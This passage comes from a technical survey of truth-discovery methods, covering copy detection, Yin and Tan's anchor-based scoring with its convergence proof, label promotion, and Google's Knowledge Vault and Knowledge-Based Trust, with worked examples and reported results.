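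None of the axioms requires a method's ratings to be correct. Coherence still holds when Sums gives the two copiers full trust and the accurate source none, because the trusted sources are those that make the highly rated claims. Monotonicity requires any new supporter to count in a claim's favour, which makes sense only if, as Singleton and Booth assume, no source copies another.

### Detecting copies

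Dong and colleagues try to identify sources that copy from others. Their main idea is that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Careful sources often agree because they are right but, like Lewis's witnesses, they seldom make the same mistake by chance.

In the bookshop test they assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. For any one question this gives:

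| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | × 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as much evidence of copying as about 33 shared correct answers. This figure depends on mistakes being spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. If many people make the same natural error, independent sources will look like copiers. Dong and colleagues extend the method for such cases.

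The algorithm must estimate both which answers are false and which sources copied, and each estimate depends on the other. It therefore estimates the copying, recounts the votes, and uses the new winning answers to estimate the copying again. Dong and colleagues stress that it must account for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied mistake wins the first vote, and the copiers then appear to share only true answers, which makes their copying hard to detect.

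When several sources give the same answer, the first one counted gets a full vote. Each later vote shrinks according to the chance that its source copied the answer from one already counted. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their answers. Their votes count for 1, 0.68 and 0.46, so the answer gets 2.14 votes instead of 3.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources on where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right every time. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, with a few changes.

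| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

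Voting gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. TruthFinder makes the same three mistakes because it accepts every claim from Source 3. Copy detection initially puts the probability of copying between Sources 1 and 2 at 0.87, because they share three answers. That probability drops to 0.18 once the recount suggests that those answers are true, while the probability of copying among the last three sources stays high. The method then gets every answer right except Carey's.

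Adding an estimate of each source's accuracy also corrects the result for Carey. Source 1's estimated accuracy rises from 0.52 in the first round to 0.97 in the eleventh, while Source 3's falls from 0.53 to 0.40. The feedback that lowered the accurate source's score under Sums now raises it, because copied votes no longer count in full.

On the bookshop data, copy detection alone got 83% of the author lists right, the same share as TruthFinder. Adding source accuracy raised this to 87%, and adding similarity as well raised it to 89%. The shops that others copied most were not especially accurate. When Dong and colleagues took a vote among the ten most copied, it was right only 58% of the time.

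They also simulated sources that tried to plant a falsehood, in competition with 25 ordinary ones. Copiers that repeated everything their leader provided failed even when there were 1,000 of them. But if they copied only half the time and otherwise answered at random, they looked independent, and six were enough to falsify one answer. Four were enough if the leader earned trust by being right about everything except the target and the others copied 80% of its answers. Planting five false answers with that strategy took more than 700 sources, whereas copiers that answered at random half the time needed no more than 100 to plant 50.

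### Stock prices and flight times

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015; first published in 2012) compared voting with 15 other methods, using facts collected in 2011 about 1,000 stocks from 55 websites and about 1,200 flights from 38. The researchers expected both sets of data to be clean, since errors can lose people money or make them miss a flight. The table shows the share of correct answers on a single day, first when each method estimated the sources' accuracy itself and then when the researchers supplied it from a checked sample.

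| Method | Stocks | Stocks, accuracy supplied | Flights | Flights, accuracy supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.908 | – | 0.864 | – |
| Sums | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.857 | 0.939 |
| Investment | 0.764 | 0.924 | 0.754 | 0.945 |
| TruthFinder | 0.911 | 0.923 | 0.793 | 0.957 |
| With copy detection | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.960 |

On the flight data, 11 of the 15 methods did worse than a plain vote because inaccurate websites copied one another. One group of five had an accuracy of 0.71, and another of four had only 0.53. Their agreement made them look reliable, so websites with the correct times got lower trust scores for disagreeing with them. This is the mechanism behind the halving, observed here in real data. When between 50% and 60% of the websites supported the most common answer, that answer was right only half the time.

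Every method beat voting when given the sources' true accuracy. So the formulas for combining claims worked reasonably well, and the problem was estimating trust from agreement alone. The researchers suggested starting from better trust values, perhaps taken from a checked sample, which is similar to adding labelled claims.

When the researchers removed copies by hand, keeping one website from each group they had identified, the accuracy of a plain vote on flights rose from 0.864 to 0.927. The best algorithm, which detected copying automatically, did only slightly better, at 0.943. On stocks it did worse than voting, because it treated figures very close to the true one as false. Accurate websites that rounded a number in the same way then looked as if they had copied each other's mistakes.

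When the researchers added websites one at a time, starting with the most useful, most methods gave their best answers with five websites for stocks and nine for flights, and got worse as more were added.

The researchers had no independent record of the correct stock figures, so they took a vote among five well-known financial websites, all of which were among the 55 sources they were scoring. A method could therefore score well by agreeing with those five sites. For flights, they used the airlines' own websites, which are a better authority but still not direct observations of the flights.

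### Simulated sources and small samples

Waguih and Berti-Équille object that tests like these compare algorithms on a small part of the data, generally less than 10%, which they consider too little to support a systematic comparison. The 100 checked books are 7.9% of the bookshop data. Waguih and Berti-Équille also found that the settings that worked best on the books did not work best on other data.

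The number of checked items and the way researchers choose them matter more than the percentage. With 100 randomly chosen books, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the gap between 87% and 89% is two books. The single-day flight results cover at most 600 answers, six for each of 100 flights. That is enough to show that copy detection beats TruthFinder by 15 points, but too few to make small differences between methods meaningful.

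Waguih and Berti-Équille generated 9,120 artificial datasets so that they would know every true answer, then used them to compare 12 algorithms, including voting, TruthFinder and several of Dong and colleagues' methods. Each dataset had 50 sources and 1,000 questions. They varied how many questions each source answered, how often it was right, and how many different answers each question received.

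When most sources were usually right, nearly every method scored close to 1. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and there were only a few competing answers, most methods did worse than random guessing, with scores between 0.1 and 0.4. Their scores rose as the number of possible answers grew, because the wrong sources were then spread across more wrong answers.

In another set of simulations, the sources ranged from always wrong to always right, a mix that Waguih and Berti-Équille think may resemble the web. Every method scored near zero, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. If accuracy did vary this widely and the wrong answers were scattered, even a plain vote should have done fairly well. The way the program placed the errors may partly explain the low scores.

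The simulations also left out copying, the main cause of failure on the flight data, so copy detection could not help. It did very badly when most sources were always wrong. With 10,000 sources and 1,000 questions, it took more than an hour and a half, compared with about two seconds for TruthFinder.

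## Labelled claims as anchors: Yin and Tan's method

On the flight data, every truth-discovery method beat a plain vote once the researchers supplied the websites' true accuracy. Measuring every website's accuracy takes much more work than checking a few claims. *Semi-supervised Truth Discovery* (Yin and Tan, 2012), a patent application that Microsoft filed in April 2011, describes a method that needs only the checked claims. Xiaoxin Yin had earlier co-written TruthFinder.

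Scores in this method run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and 0 means no confidence either way. The labelled claims are the anchors and keep a score of 1 throughout. They might come from a government website, an encyclopedia's verified entries or a human checker. An operator can also label known falsehoods and hold them at −1.

### Links between claims

Every dot in the graph is a claim. Websites come in only because they determine some of the links, of which there are three kinds:

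- Two claims from the same website have a link with a positive weight, α, which is less than 1. If they appear together on several websites, the weight is α times the number of websites.
- Two claims that support each other have a link with a weight of up to 1. The patent application's example is a company with 21,000 employees according to one claim and 21,500 according to another.
- Two claims that conflict have a link with a negative weight, down to −1. A company can't have been founded in both New Mexico and Washington.

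No other pairs are linked. Someone who knows the subject has to write the function that measures how strongly two claims support or contradict each other. A website's trust score is the average score of its claims.

### The loss function

The method searches for the scores that best fit the links. Yin and Tan first consider the simplest measure of misfit, which is the squared difference between the scores of each linked pair, multiplied by the link's weight. This works for claims that support each other. But if the measure leaves out conflicts, giving every claim a score of 1 fits perfectly. If it includes them as negative weights, the misfit may have many separate low points, and a computer could stop at one well above the lowest.

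They therefore change the sign inside the square:

loss = ½ × sum over all i and j of |w_ij| × (c_i − s_ij × c_j)²

Here c_i is the score of claim i, w_ij is the weight of its link to claim j, and s_ij is −1 if the two conflict and 1 otherwise. The ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. A supporting pair adds nothing to the loss when its scores are equal, and a conflicting pair adds nothing when its scores are opposite, such as 0.8 and −0.8. Each term is a square, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

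At the bottom of the bowl, a small change in any unlabelled score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the slope to zero gives, for every unlabelled claim:

score = sum of (weight × neighbour's score) / sum of |weight|

So the best score for a claim is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, with the sign reversed for neighbours that contradict it. There is one such equation for each unlabelled claim, and matrix algebra solves them all at once:

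c_u = (I − P_uu)⁻¹ P_ul c_l

In this formula, c_l lists the anchors' scores, c_u lists the unknown scores, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of P holds one claim's link weights, divided by the sum of their absolute values. P_uu is the part of P for links among unlabelled claims, and P_ul is the part for links from unlabelled claims to anchors.

The formula is impractical for large collections, since a hundred thousand claims already produce a matrix with ten billion entries. Yin and Tan reach the same answer by repeating two steps:

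1. Replace every score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.
2. Set the anchors back to their original values.

Even storing the links would be a problem, because a million claims on one website form about 500 billion pairs. The program avoids listing the pairs by adding up the scores of each website's claims in each round and using that total for every claim on the site.

### Claims with no path to an anchor

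As with Li and Chen's documents, the links alone can't determine the scores of claims that have no path to an anchor. If two such claims contradict each other and link to nothing else, scores of 0.9 and −0.9 give a loss of zero, but so do −0.9 and 0.9. Repeated averaging doesn't help either, because two isolated claims that support each other and start at 0.2 and 0.8 swap scores in every round.

Yin and Tan solve this by adding an artificial "neutral" claim, which always has a score of 0 and a link to every unlabelled claim. They offer two ways to set the weight of these links. It can be the same constant everywhere, or it can be a small fraction, μ, of the total weight of a claim's other links. With the second rule and μ = 0.1, the update becomes:

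new score = weighted average of the other neighbours / 1.1

The two isolated claims still swap scores, but each score is also divided by 1.1 every round, so both approach 0. That is a sensible score for a claim the anchors provide no information about. TrustRank also gives 0 to pages that its seeds don't reach, but 0 is its lowest possible score, whereas Yin and Tan's method ranks an unreached claim above one that contradicts an anchor.

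### Why the scores converge

The neutral claim also guarantees that the scores converge to the same values from any starting point. With μ = 0.1, it accounts for 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh, of the total weight in a claim's new score. Unlabelled neighbours therefore account for at most ten elevenths, and less if the claim also links to an anchor. This means the absolute values of the entries in each row of P_uu add up to less than 1, which the proof of convergence relies on.

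1. Run the procedure twice with the same anchors but different starting scores. Let d be the largest gap between the two runs on any unlabelled claim.
2. In the next round, the anchors and the neutral claim contribute the same amount in both runs, so they add nothing to the gap. The unlabelled neighbours add at most 10/11 of d. Conflicts reverse the sign of a contribution but don't make it larger.
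3. The largest gap is therefore at most (10/11)d after one round and (10/11)^t × d after t rounds, which approaches zero. The starting scores have no lasting effect.
4. Now compare a single run with itself one round later. By the same argument, the largest change in each round is at most 10/11 of the largest change in the round before. If the first round changes no score by more than x, all the later rounds together can't change any score by more than 10x. The scores therefore can't drift or oscillate forever, and they approach a fixed point.
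5. If there were two fixed points, another round would leave the gap between them unchanged, but it would also have to shrink the gap to at most 10/11 of its size. Only a gap of zero satisfies both conditions, so there is just one fixed point.

At that point every unlabelled score is the weighted average of its neighbours, which is the condition for the lowest loss. The proof also bounds the number of rounds. Even if one run starts every unlabelled claim at −1 and another starts them all at 1, their scores differ by at most 0.01 after 56 rounds.

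Yin and Tan give a second argument for uniqueness, which relies on I − P_uu being positive-definite and therefore having an inverse. This argument can fail when some claims have many more links than others. For example, it fails at μ = 0.1 when one unlabelled claim has equal links to three others, which have no further links except to the neutral claim. Uniqueness still holds, because the proof above doesn't need I − P_uu to be positive-definite.

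### Decay with distance

The patent application illustrates the neutral claim with a chain of one anchor and three unlabelled claims. The first claim comes from the same website as the anchor. The second resembles the first, and the third comes from the same website as the second. All three links have a weight of 1.

Without the neutral claim, all three claims score 1, and so would the last claim in a chain of a thousand. Yin and Tan consider this unreasonable because each link adds some uncertainty. With the neutral claim and μ = 0.1, the equations are:

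- first claim = (1 + second claim)/2.2
- second claim = (first claim + third claim)/2.2
- third claim = second claim/1.1

| Round | Anchor | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Fixed point | 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

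We get the same fixed point if we remove the neutral claim and divide each weighted average by 1.1. Yin and Tan call this propagation decay. It is the generic update from the first section, with a starting value of 0 and a damping factor of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. ClaimTrust uses similar mathematics for retrieved documents.

The designer chooses the amount of decay; it is not a measurement of how often a link misleads. If the neutral links instead have a constant weight of 0.1, the three scores are 0.79, 0.67 and 0.61. In one of the patent application's examples, a website shows only claims that score above 0.5, so it would hide the third claim under the first rule but show it with the constant weight.

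The constant weight also works badly when some claims have far more links than others. Yin and Tan note that a single claim on the web may have millions of links. For a claim with a million links of weight 1, a neutral link of weight 0.1 is about a ten-millionth of the total. Scores then hardly decay at that claim, and the proof guarantees convergence only after tens of millions of rounds. Yin and Tan recommend the proportional rule for such data.

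### Judging a website by one claim

A larger example in the patent application has seven claims about a man called John Doe, from three websites. The only anchor is the date of birth given on Site 2. The application predicts which claims will score high and low but gives no numbers. The scores below assume that α is 0.5, μ is 0.1, the two estimates of his net worth have a similarity of 0.9, and the two birth dates conflict completely.

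| Claim | Website | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1 May 1950 (anchor) | Site 2 | 1 |
| Net worth of 150 million | Site 2 | 0.61 |
| Another claim | Sites 1 and 2 | 0.61 |
| Net worth of 140 million | Site 1 | 0.53 |
| Another claim | Site 1 | 0.52 |
| Born 12 June 1953 | Site 3 | −0.84 |
| Another claim | Site 3 | −0.76 |

The sites' trust scores are 0.55, 0.74 and −0.80. The method has used one checked date to score six other claims and three websites. TruthFinder uses no labelled claims, so it would have had to score the two dates from the pattern of agreement alone.

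But some of these scores rest on little evidence. Site 3's other claim gets −0.76 only because the site was wrong about a birthday. The method takes an average, which doesn't reflect how many labelled claims a website got right or wrong. If a spammer's new website copies one anchor and adds a falsehood on a subject that no other site covers, the falsehood scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, the same as if the site had copied a hundred anchors.

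The rule for conflicts also has a weakness. Reversing the sign makes sense for a yes-or-no question, where one answer must be true if the other is false, but less sense for a date of birth. Suppose an anchor gives the right date and ten websites, which make no other claims, each give a different wrong one. Each wrong date's score falls because it contradicts the anchor, but rises because it contradicts nine other low-scoring dates. All ten end up at −0.05, whereas a single wrong date would have scored −0.91. The right date still ranks first, but ten websites that are certainly wrong score nearly the same as websites about which nothing is known.

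### When the anchor is false

As with the register in the Hall example, the method calculates scores the same way when an anchor is false. If the anchor in the three-claim chain is wrongly labelled true, the other scores are still 0.70, 0.54 and 0.49. The correct label of −1 would make them −0.70, −0.54 and −0.49, and the proof applies equally to both sets of scores.

The same applies to the John Doe example. If he was born in 1953, Site 3 was right, but its date still scores −0.84 and its trust score is still −0.80. More rounds can't correct this, because the second step restores the false anchor every time. In a plain vote, other websites could outnumber the false claim.

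The harm a bad label does depends on where the label is. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) studied a method that spreads labels between similar items. That method has the same closed-form solution as Yin and Tan's, but no conflicts or neutral claim. In the test, it sorted 50,000 images of handwritten digits into two classes, with only 50 of them labelled. Reversing two of those labels (4%) was enough to raise the error rate to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers chose labels that would do the most damage, so an accidental mistake would probably do less, but an attacker may need to change only a few anchors.

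Li and colleagues report in their survey that even a small set of labelled truths could improve truth discovery. *MedTruth* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests a related method that gives extra weight to agreement with a group of trusted "reference" sources. In its simulation, 100 sources answered 100 questions, each with ten possible answers. Reference sources were wrong 5% of the time and the others 95%. With only six reference sources, the method got every answer right. A plain vote would have struggled, since the right answer would get about 10.4 votes on average and each wrong one about 10.0.

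Deng and colleagues then made the reference sources less accurate, and the method's error rate rose. Their method has a setting for how strongly these sources influence the result. *On the discovery of continuous truth* (2018) likewise treats known truths as an adjustable influence. Enough contradicting evidence can override an adjustable anchor, but a large group of copied errors can also override it more easily.

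### Promoting claims to anchors

The patent application suggests a way to get more anchors without checking more claims. An online encyclopedia could relabel an unverified entry as verified once its claims score above some threshold. The same paragraph also describes the system downloading claims from verified entries to use as anchors. If an operator does both, claims verified only by the algorithm's scores become anchors for later scoring.

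In the three-claim chain, a threshold of 0.7 is enough to promote everything:

| | Anchor | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| After promoting the first claim | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| After promoting the other two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first claim scores 0.702, just over the threshold. Fixing that score at 1 raises the third claim's score from 0.49 to 0.704, so both remaining claims qualify the next time, even though nobody has checked anything new. With a threshold of 0.75, none of the three would have qualified.

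Promotion also cancels the decay that the neutral claim was meant to provide. In a very long chain, the claim next to the anchor scores about 0.64. If the threshold is 0.6, that claim becomes an anchor, and the next one then scores at least 0.64 and is promoted too. This repeats until every claim in the chain, even one a thousand links from the only checked fact, has the same status as that fact.

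Suppose someone later discovers that the original anchor was false and removes its label. Before any promotion, the other three claims would have lost their only support and their scores would have fallen to 0. After promotion, they stay at 1 because they are now anchors. The false claim, now unlabelled, gets a new score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, from the first claim. This is above the threshold, so the system verifies it again. The support is circular, because the first claim's own label originally depended on the false claim. To correct the mistake, the operator needs a record of which labels came from outside, so that they can delete every promoted label and recalculate the scores from the checked claims alone.

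Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) used promotion on a large scale, although with a different learning method. NELL extracted facts from the web and added the ones it was confident about to a knowledge base. Each of its learning programs then retrained on the updated knowledge base (Mitchell, 2010). After 67 days, NELL had collected more than 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct (Carlson, 2010). About 63,000 false beliefs were therefore available for the next round of training. The estimate doesn't show how many of these false beliefs resulted from earlier errors.

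## Google's Knowledge Vault and Knowledge-Based Trust

A program that collects facts from the web, as NELL did, can record a false claim either because a website is wrong or because the program misreads a correct one. The methods in the earlier sections assume that each source's claims are known. Google researchers could not assume this when they tried to extend the company's Knowledge Graph, the database behind the fact panels in its search results. They used the term "knowledge fusion" for estimating which facts are true from what several unreliable programs extract from many unreliable websites.

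The programs, called extractors, turn web pages into triples. A triple is a claim written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962). An extractor has to find the words that express the fact, work out which person or thing they refer to, and choose the right relation.

All three steps often go wrong. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues estimated in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* that only about 30% of the extracted triples were correct. They examined 25 of the false triples and found that only one was actually stated on the web page. In 11, the extractor had misidentified part of the fact, for instance by taking part of an album's title as the artist. Eleven named the wrong thing, such as the novel *Les Misérables* instead of the Broadway show, and five had the wrong relation. Some triples had more than one error.

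A talk with the same title, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, 2014), shows how such mistakes can distort a vote. The extractors reported Barack Obama's nationality as American 2,481 times and as Kenyan 2,087 times. Some pages claimed he was Kenyan, but one of the 2,087 reports came from a Ugandan newspaper article in which Obama said that the US would respect the winner of Kenya's election.

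### Knowledge Vault

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) combined the extractors' reports with what Google could already infer from Freebase, a curated database of 637 million facts. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that Freebase was 99% accurate. But it was very incomplete, with no place of birth for 71% of the people in it.

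The system first used Freebase to train its extractors. If Freebase listed two people as married, the system looked for sentences that mentioned both and learned which wordings tend to express marriage. Other extractors used page layout, tables, and labels that site owners had added for search engines. Together, the extractors produced 1.6 billion different triples.

For each relation, a classifier learned how much weight to give each extractor. Its inputs were the extractor's average confidence in a triple and the square root of the number of sources where the extractor had found it. Taking the square root reduced the advantage of facts that thousands of websites repeat. The system counted each website only once, as a simple precaution against copying.

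Freebase then supplied a prior, the probability that a triple is true, estimated without evidence from the web. One program searched the database for patterns and learned, for example, that two people with a child in common are likely to be married and that siblings often go to the same school. A neural network trained on the same database predicted missing facts about equally well.

The researchers illustrate the prior with the ice hockey player Barry Richter. Two sentences suggested indirectly that he had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the extractors gave this a probability of only 0.14. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, which increased the probability to 0.61. The claim was true, but because the prior favors typical claims, it would also increase the probability of a false claim that some other Madison native had studied there.

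Adding the prior increased the number of triples with a probability of at least 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million. About a third of the 271 million were new to Freebase.

### Separating the page from the reader

*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* treated every combination of a web page and an extractor as a separate source. This allowed the use of existing truth-discovery methods, but an extractor that made the same mistake on a thousand pages counted as a thousand agreeing sources. Triples with 1,000 such sources were right only about 75% of the time. Among triples with the same number of sources, those found by at least eight extractors were much more accurate than those found by only one.

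Another problem was that half of these combined sources supplied only one triple. Each source started with an assumed accuracy of 0.8. If nothing contradicted its only triple, the triple got a probability of 0.8 from the source, and the source then got an accuracy of 0.8 from the triple. Further rounds left the source's score at the starting guess, with no evidence to support it.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, instead estimate whether a page really states a triple and which answer to each question is true, neither of which is directly observed. The method repeats four steps.

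1. **Estimate what each page states.** Every extractor has a recall, the chance that it finds a triple that is on the page, and a false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports one that isn't. An extractor that reports the triple multiplies the odds that the page states it by recall/false-alarm rate. One that doesn't multiplies them by (1 − recall)/(1 − false-alarm rate).
2. **Estimate which answers are true.** Each page votes for the answers it seems to state. A page with accuracy A has a vote of ln(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers, multiplied by the probability that the page states the answer. The method converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1 for each question.
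3. **Update each source's accuracy.** As in TruthFinder, this is the average probability that its claims are true, but now weighted by the probability that it states them:

   accuracy = sum of (P(stated) × P(true)) / sum of P(stated)

4. **Update the extractors.** An extractor's reliability rises if it reports triples that the pages probably state.

The paper applies the first two steps to eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. The extractors report each nationality 12 times, so counting the reports gives a tie. But the three best extractors mostly agree, and many of the Kenyan reports come only from the two worst. Once the method discounts the misreadings, four pages support "American" and two support "Kenyan". If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, "American"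 gets a probability of 0.995.

A similar calculation shows how the distinction changes a website's score. Suppose a site correctly gives three dates for Dr Hall. Extractors 1 and 2 each have a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Extractor 3 has a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and it twice attaches the year 1925 to the wrong event. We take the probability that each claim is true from other websites and hold it fixed.

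| Triple | Reported by | P(stated) | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1900 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Entered medical school 1920 | 1, 2 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Qualified 1925 | 1, 2 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Born 1925 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Entered medical school 1925 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If we assume the site states everything the extractors report, its accuracy is the unweighted average of the last column, 0.58. Weighting each triple by the probability that the site states it raises the accuracy to 0.93.

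This works because the better extractors did not make the same mistakes. If all three had misread the page in the same way, the method would attribute the wrong dates to the site and score it at 0.58. The formula treats the extractors' errors as independent, but the researchers acknowledge that many of Google's extractors used the same software to identify people and things.

### Scoring 5.6 million websites

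The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion web pages. About three quarters of the pages supplied fewer than five triples, too few to judge each page separately, so one version of the method merged small sources from the same website. 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites had at least five triples that had probably been extracted correctly. Just over half of these websites scored above 0.8.

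There was no list of websites' true accuracies, so the main test measured how well the method judged triples. In the table, the gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between a triple's predicted probability and the share of triples with that prediction that were true. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when true triples rank above false ones. "Default" means every source started with the same accuracy, and "Freebase" means each source's starting accuracy came from comparing its triples with Freebase.

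| Method | Gap, default | Gap, Freebase | Ranking, default | Ranking, Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors not separated | 25 | 6.6 | 0.454 | 0.630 |
| Errors separated | 20 | 6.3 | 0.439 | 0.693 |
| Errors separated, small sources merged | 14 | 6.2 | 0.449 | 0.631 |

Using Freebase to set the starting accuracies helped far more than separating the two kinds of error. With default starting values, separation made the probabilities more realistic but did not improve the ranking. Freebase is a large set of anchors here, although later rounds can override the starting accuracies.

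The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of these anchors, because Freebase labels also determined which triples counted as true in the test. In the earlier fusion experiments, using a tenth of the labels to set the starting accuracies raised the ranking score only from 0.499 to 0.511, while using all of them raised it to 0.589. Some of that difference may come from testing the method on the same labels used to set it up.

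To check the website scores more directly, the researchers examined ten triples from each of 100 random sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Of the other 15, twelve offered mostly trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that listed each film's language as Hindi, and the rest had off-topic triples or extraction errors. None failed because its facts were wrong. This is good evidence that a high score usually meant accurate facts, but the researchers did not similarly check a random sample of low-scoring sites.

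Knowledge-Based Trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank in a sample of 2,000 websites. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. So this score measured something other than popularity. The manual check is much stronger evidence that it measured accuracy, because a random number would also be unrelated to PageRank.

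As with Yin and Tan's method, a site can raise its score by copying true facts, even trivial ones. Suppose the site about Dr Hall really did state the two wrong dates and therefore scored 0.58. If it copied 20 true facts from an encyclopedia, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, its score would rise to 0.88 without correcting either date. The researchers suggested giving trivial facts less weight and detecting copied content, but had not found a reliable way to detect copying across billions of sources.

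### When the reference is incomplete

Freebase lists true facts, but training and testing also require false ones. The researchers obtained most of these with a rule they call the local closed-world assumption:

- If Freebase contains the triple, it is true.
- If Freebase gives only other answers for the same subject and relation, the triple is false.
- If Freebase gives no answer, the triple gets no label and the researchers leave it out.

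The rule works well for dates of birth, because a person has only one, but badly for film casts, because Freebase often listed only about five actors and most films have 10 to 20. If a website correctly names all 15 actors in a film and Freebase lists five of them, the rule marks the other ten as false. The site's starting accuracy on this film is then 0.33, while a site that names only those five actors gets 1.

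Later rounds don't fully correct this, because the method also assumes that each question has only one true answer. The probabilities of the 15 actors can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.07. The researchers argued that the assumption works in practice because very few questions had more than one known true answer. But that count also relied on Freebase, which may have lacked the other answers.

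*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* examines 20 triples that were labeled false even though the system had given them a probability of 1. Ten were correct but mislabeled. Five of these were true answers missing from Freebase, and the other five were more specific or more general than Freebase's answer, such as "New York City" instead of "USA". Eight were extraction errors. Freebase was wrong about one, and the last was unclear.

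Knowledge Vault's measured accuracy was different when human raters judged which triples were true. The table shows how often each part of the system ranked a random true triple above a random false one, first according to the Freebase-based labels and then according to the raters.

| | Freebase-based labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.943 | 0.843 |
| Extractors only | 0.872 | 0.852 |
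| Both | 0.959 | 0.869 |

The researchers thought the drop was small enough to justify the rule. But the combined system ranked about 4% of pairs in the wrong order by the Freebase-based labels and 13% by the human labels. The prior's score fell the most. It had learned from Freebase, so grading it against Freebase partly measured how well it reproduced that database, including its gaps. The extractors did slightly better than the prior by the human labels.

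The third part of the rule drops every question for which Freebase has no answer, so the tests covered only combinations of subject and relation for which Freebase already had an entry. A system for filling gaps in the database would do much of its work on the questions that the tests left out.

### What Google did with the scores

Knowledge Vault contributed little to the Knowledge Graph. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Dong co-wrote, explains that Google expected facts in the Knowledge Graph to be 99% accurate and that too few new triples met this standard. In the earlier fusion experiments, triples with a predicted probability above 0.9 were right 94% of the time. Even if half of the apparent errors were correct, as in the sample of 20, accuracy would be only 97%.

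Weikum and colleagues give three reasons for the shortfall. Knowledge Vault could add facts only about people and things already in the database, and the Knowledge Graph already covered the popular ones well. The extractors made so many errors that fusion had to discard most of what they found, and fusion could not recover facts the extractors had missed. Accuracy in real use could be lower than in the tests because of the rule for labelling false triples.

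The amount of new information was also small. A third of 271 million is about 90 million facts, or 0.5% of the 18 billion then in the Knowledge Graph. Dong (2023) concluded in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* that carefully curated databases were still the best sources for this kind of knowledge. Ceres, a later project at Amazon, concentrated on reading pages correctly in the first place. According to Weikum and colleagues, it extracted information from structured web pages with over 90% accuracy, compared with 43% for Knowledge Vault.

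Google does not appear to have used Knowledge-Based Trust to rank search results. When the paper attracted attention in 2015, a Google spokesperson called it research and said, "We don't have any specific plans to implement it in our products", according to Communications of the ACM's *True or False?*. In 2019 Danny Sullivan, Google's search spokesperson, said that its systems could not verify accuracy and relied on signs of relevance and authority, according to Search Engine Land's *Content accuracy is not a ranking factor*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024) quotes later, less categorical comments in which he said that Google has "systems that try to detect if content has reliable information" and has discussed consensus about facts, though he did not say how those systems work.

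Website owners therefore had no known reason to pad their pages with easy facts to raise this score, and the 2015 results don't show how well the score would have worked if they had done so.

The method did find a use in tools that help people add facts to databases. Weikum and colleagues describe one called FACTY, which looks for evidence for proposed facts on specialised subjects such as cheeses and yoga poses. It found support for 60% of the correct facts, but also for many incorrect ones. After it took the reliability of the evidence into account, it verified only 50% of the correct facts. FACTY saves human editors a lot of work, but 16% of the facts it verified were false.

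## ClaimTrust: scoring the documents a language model retrieves

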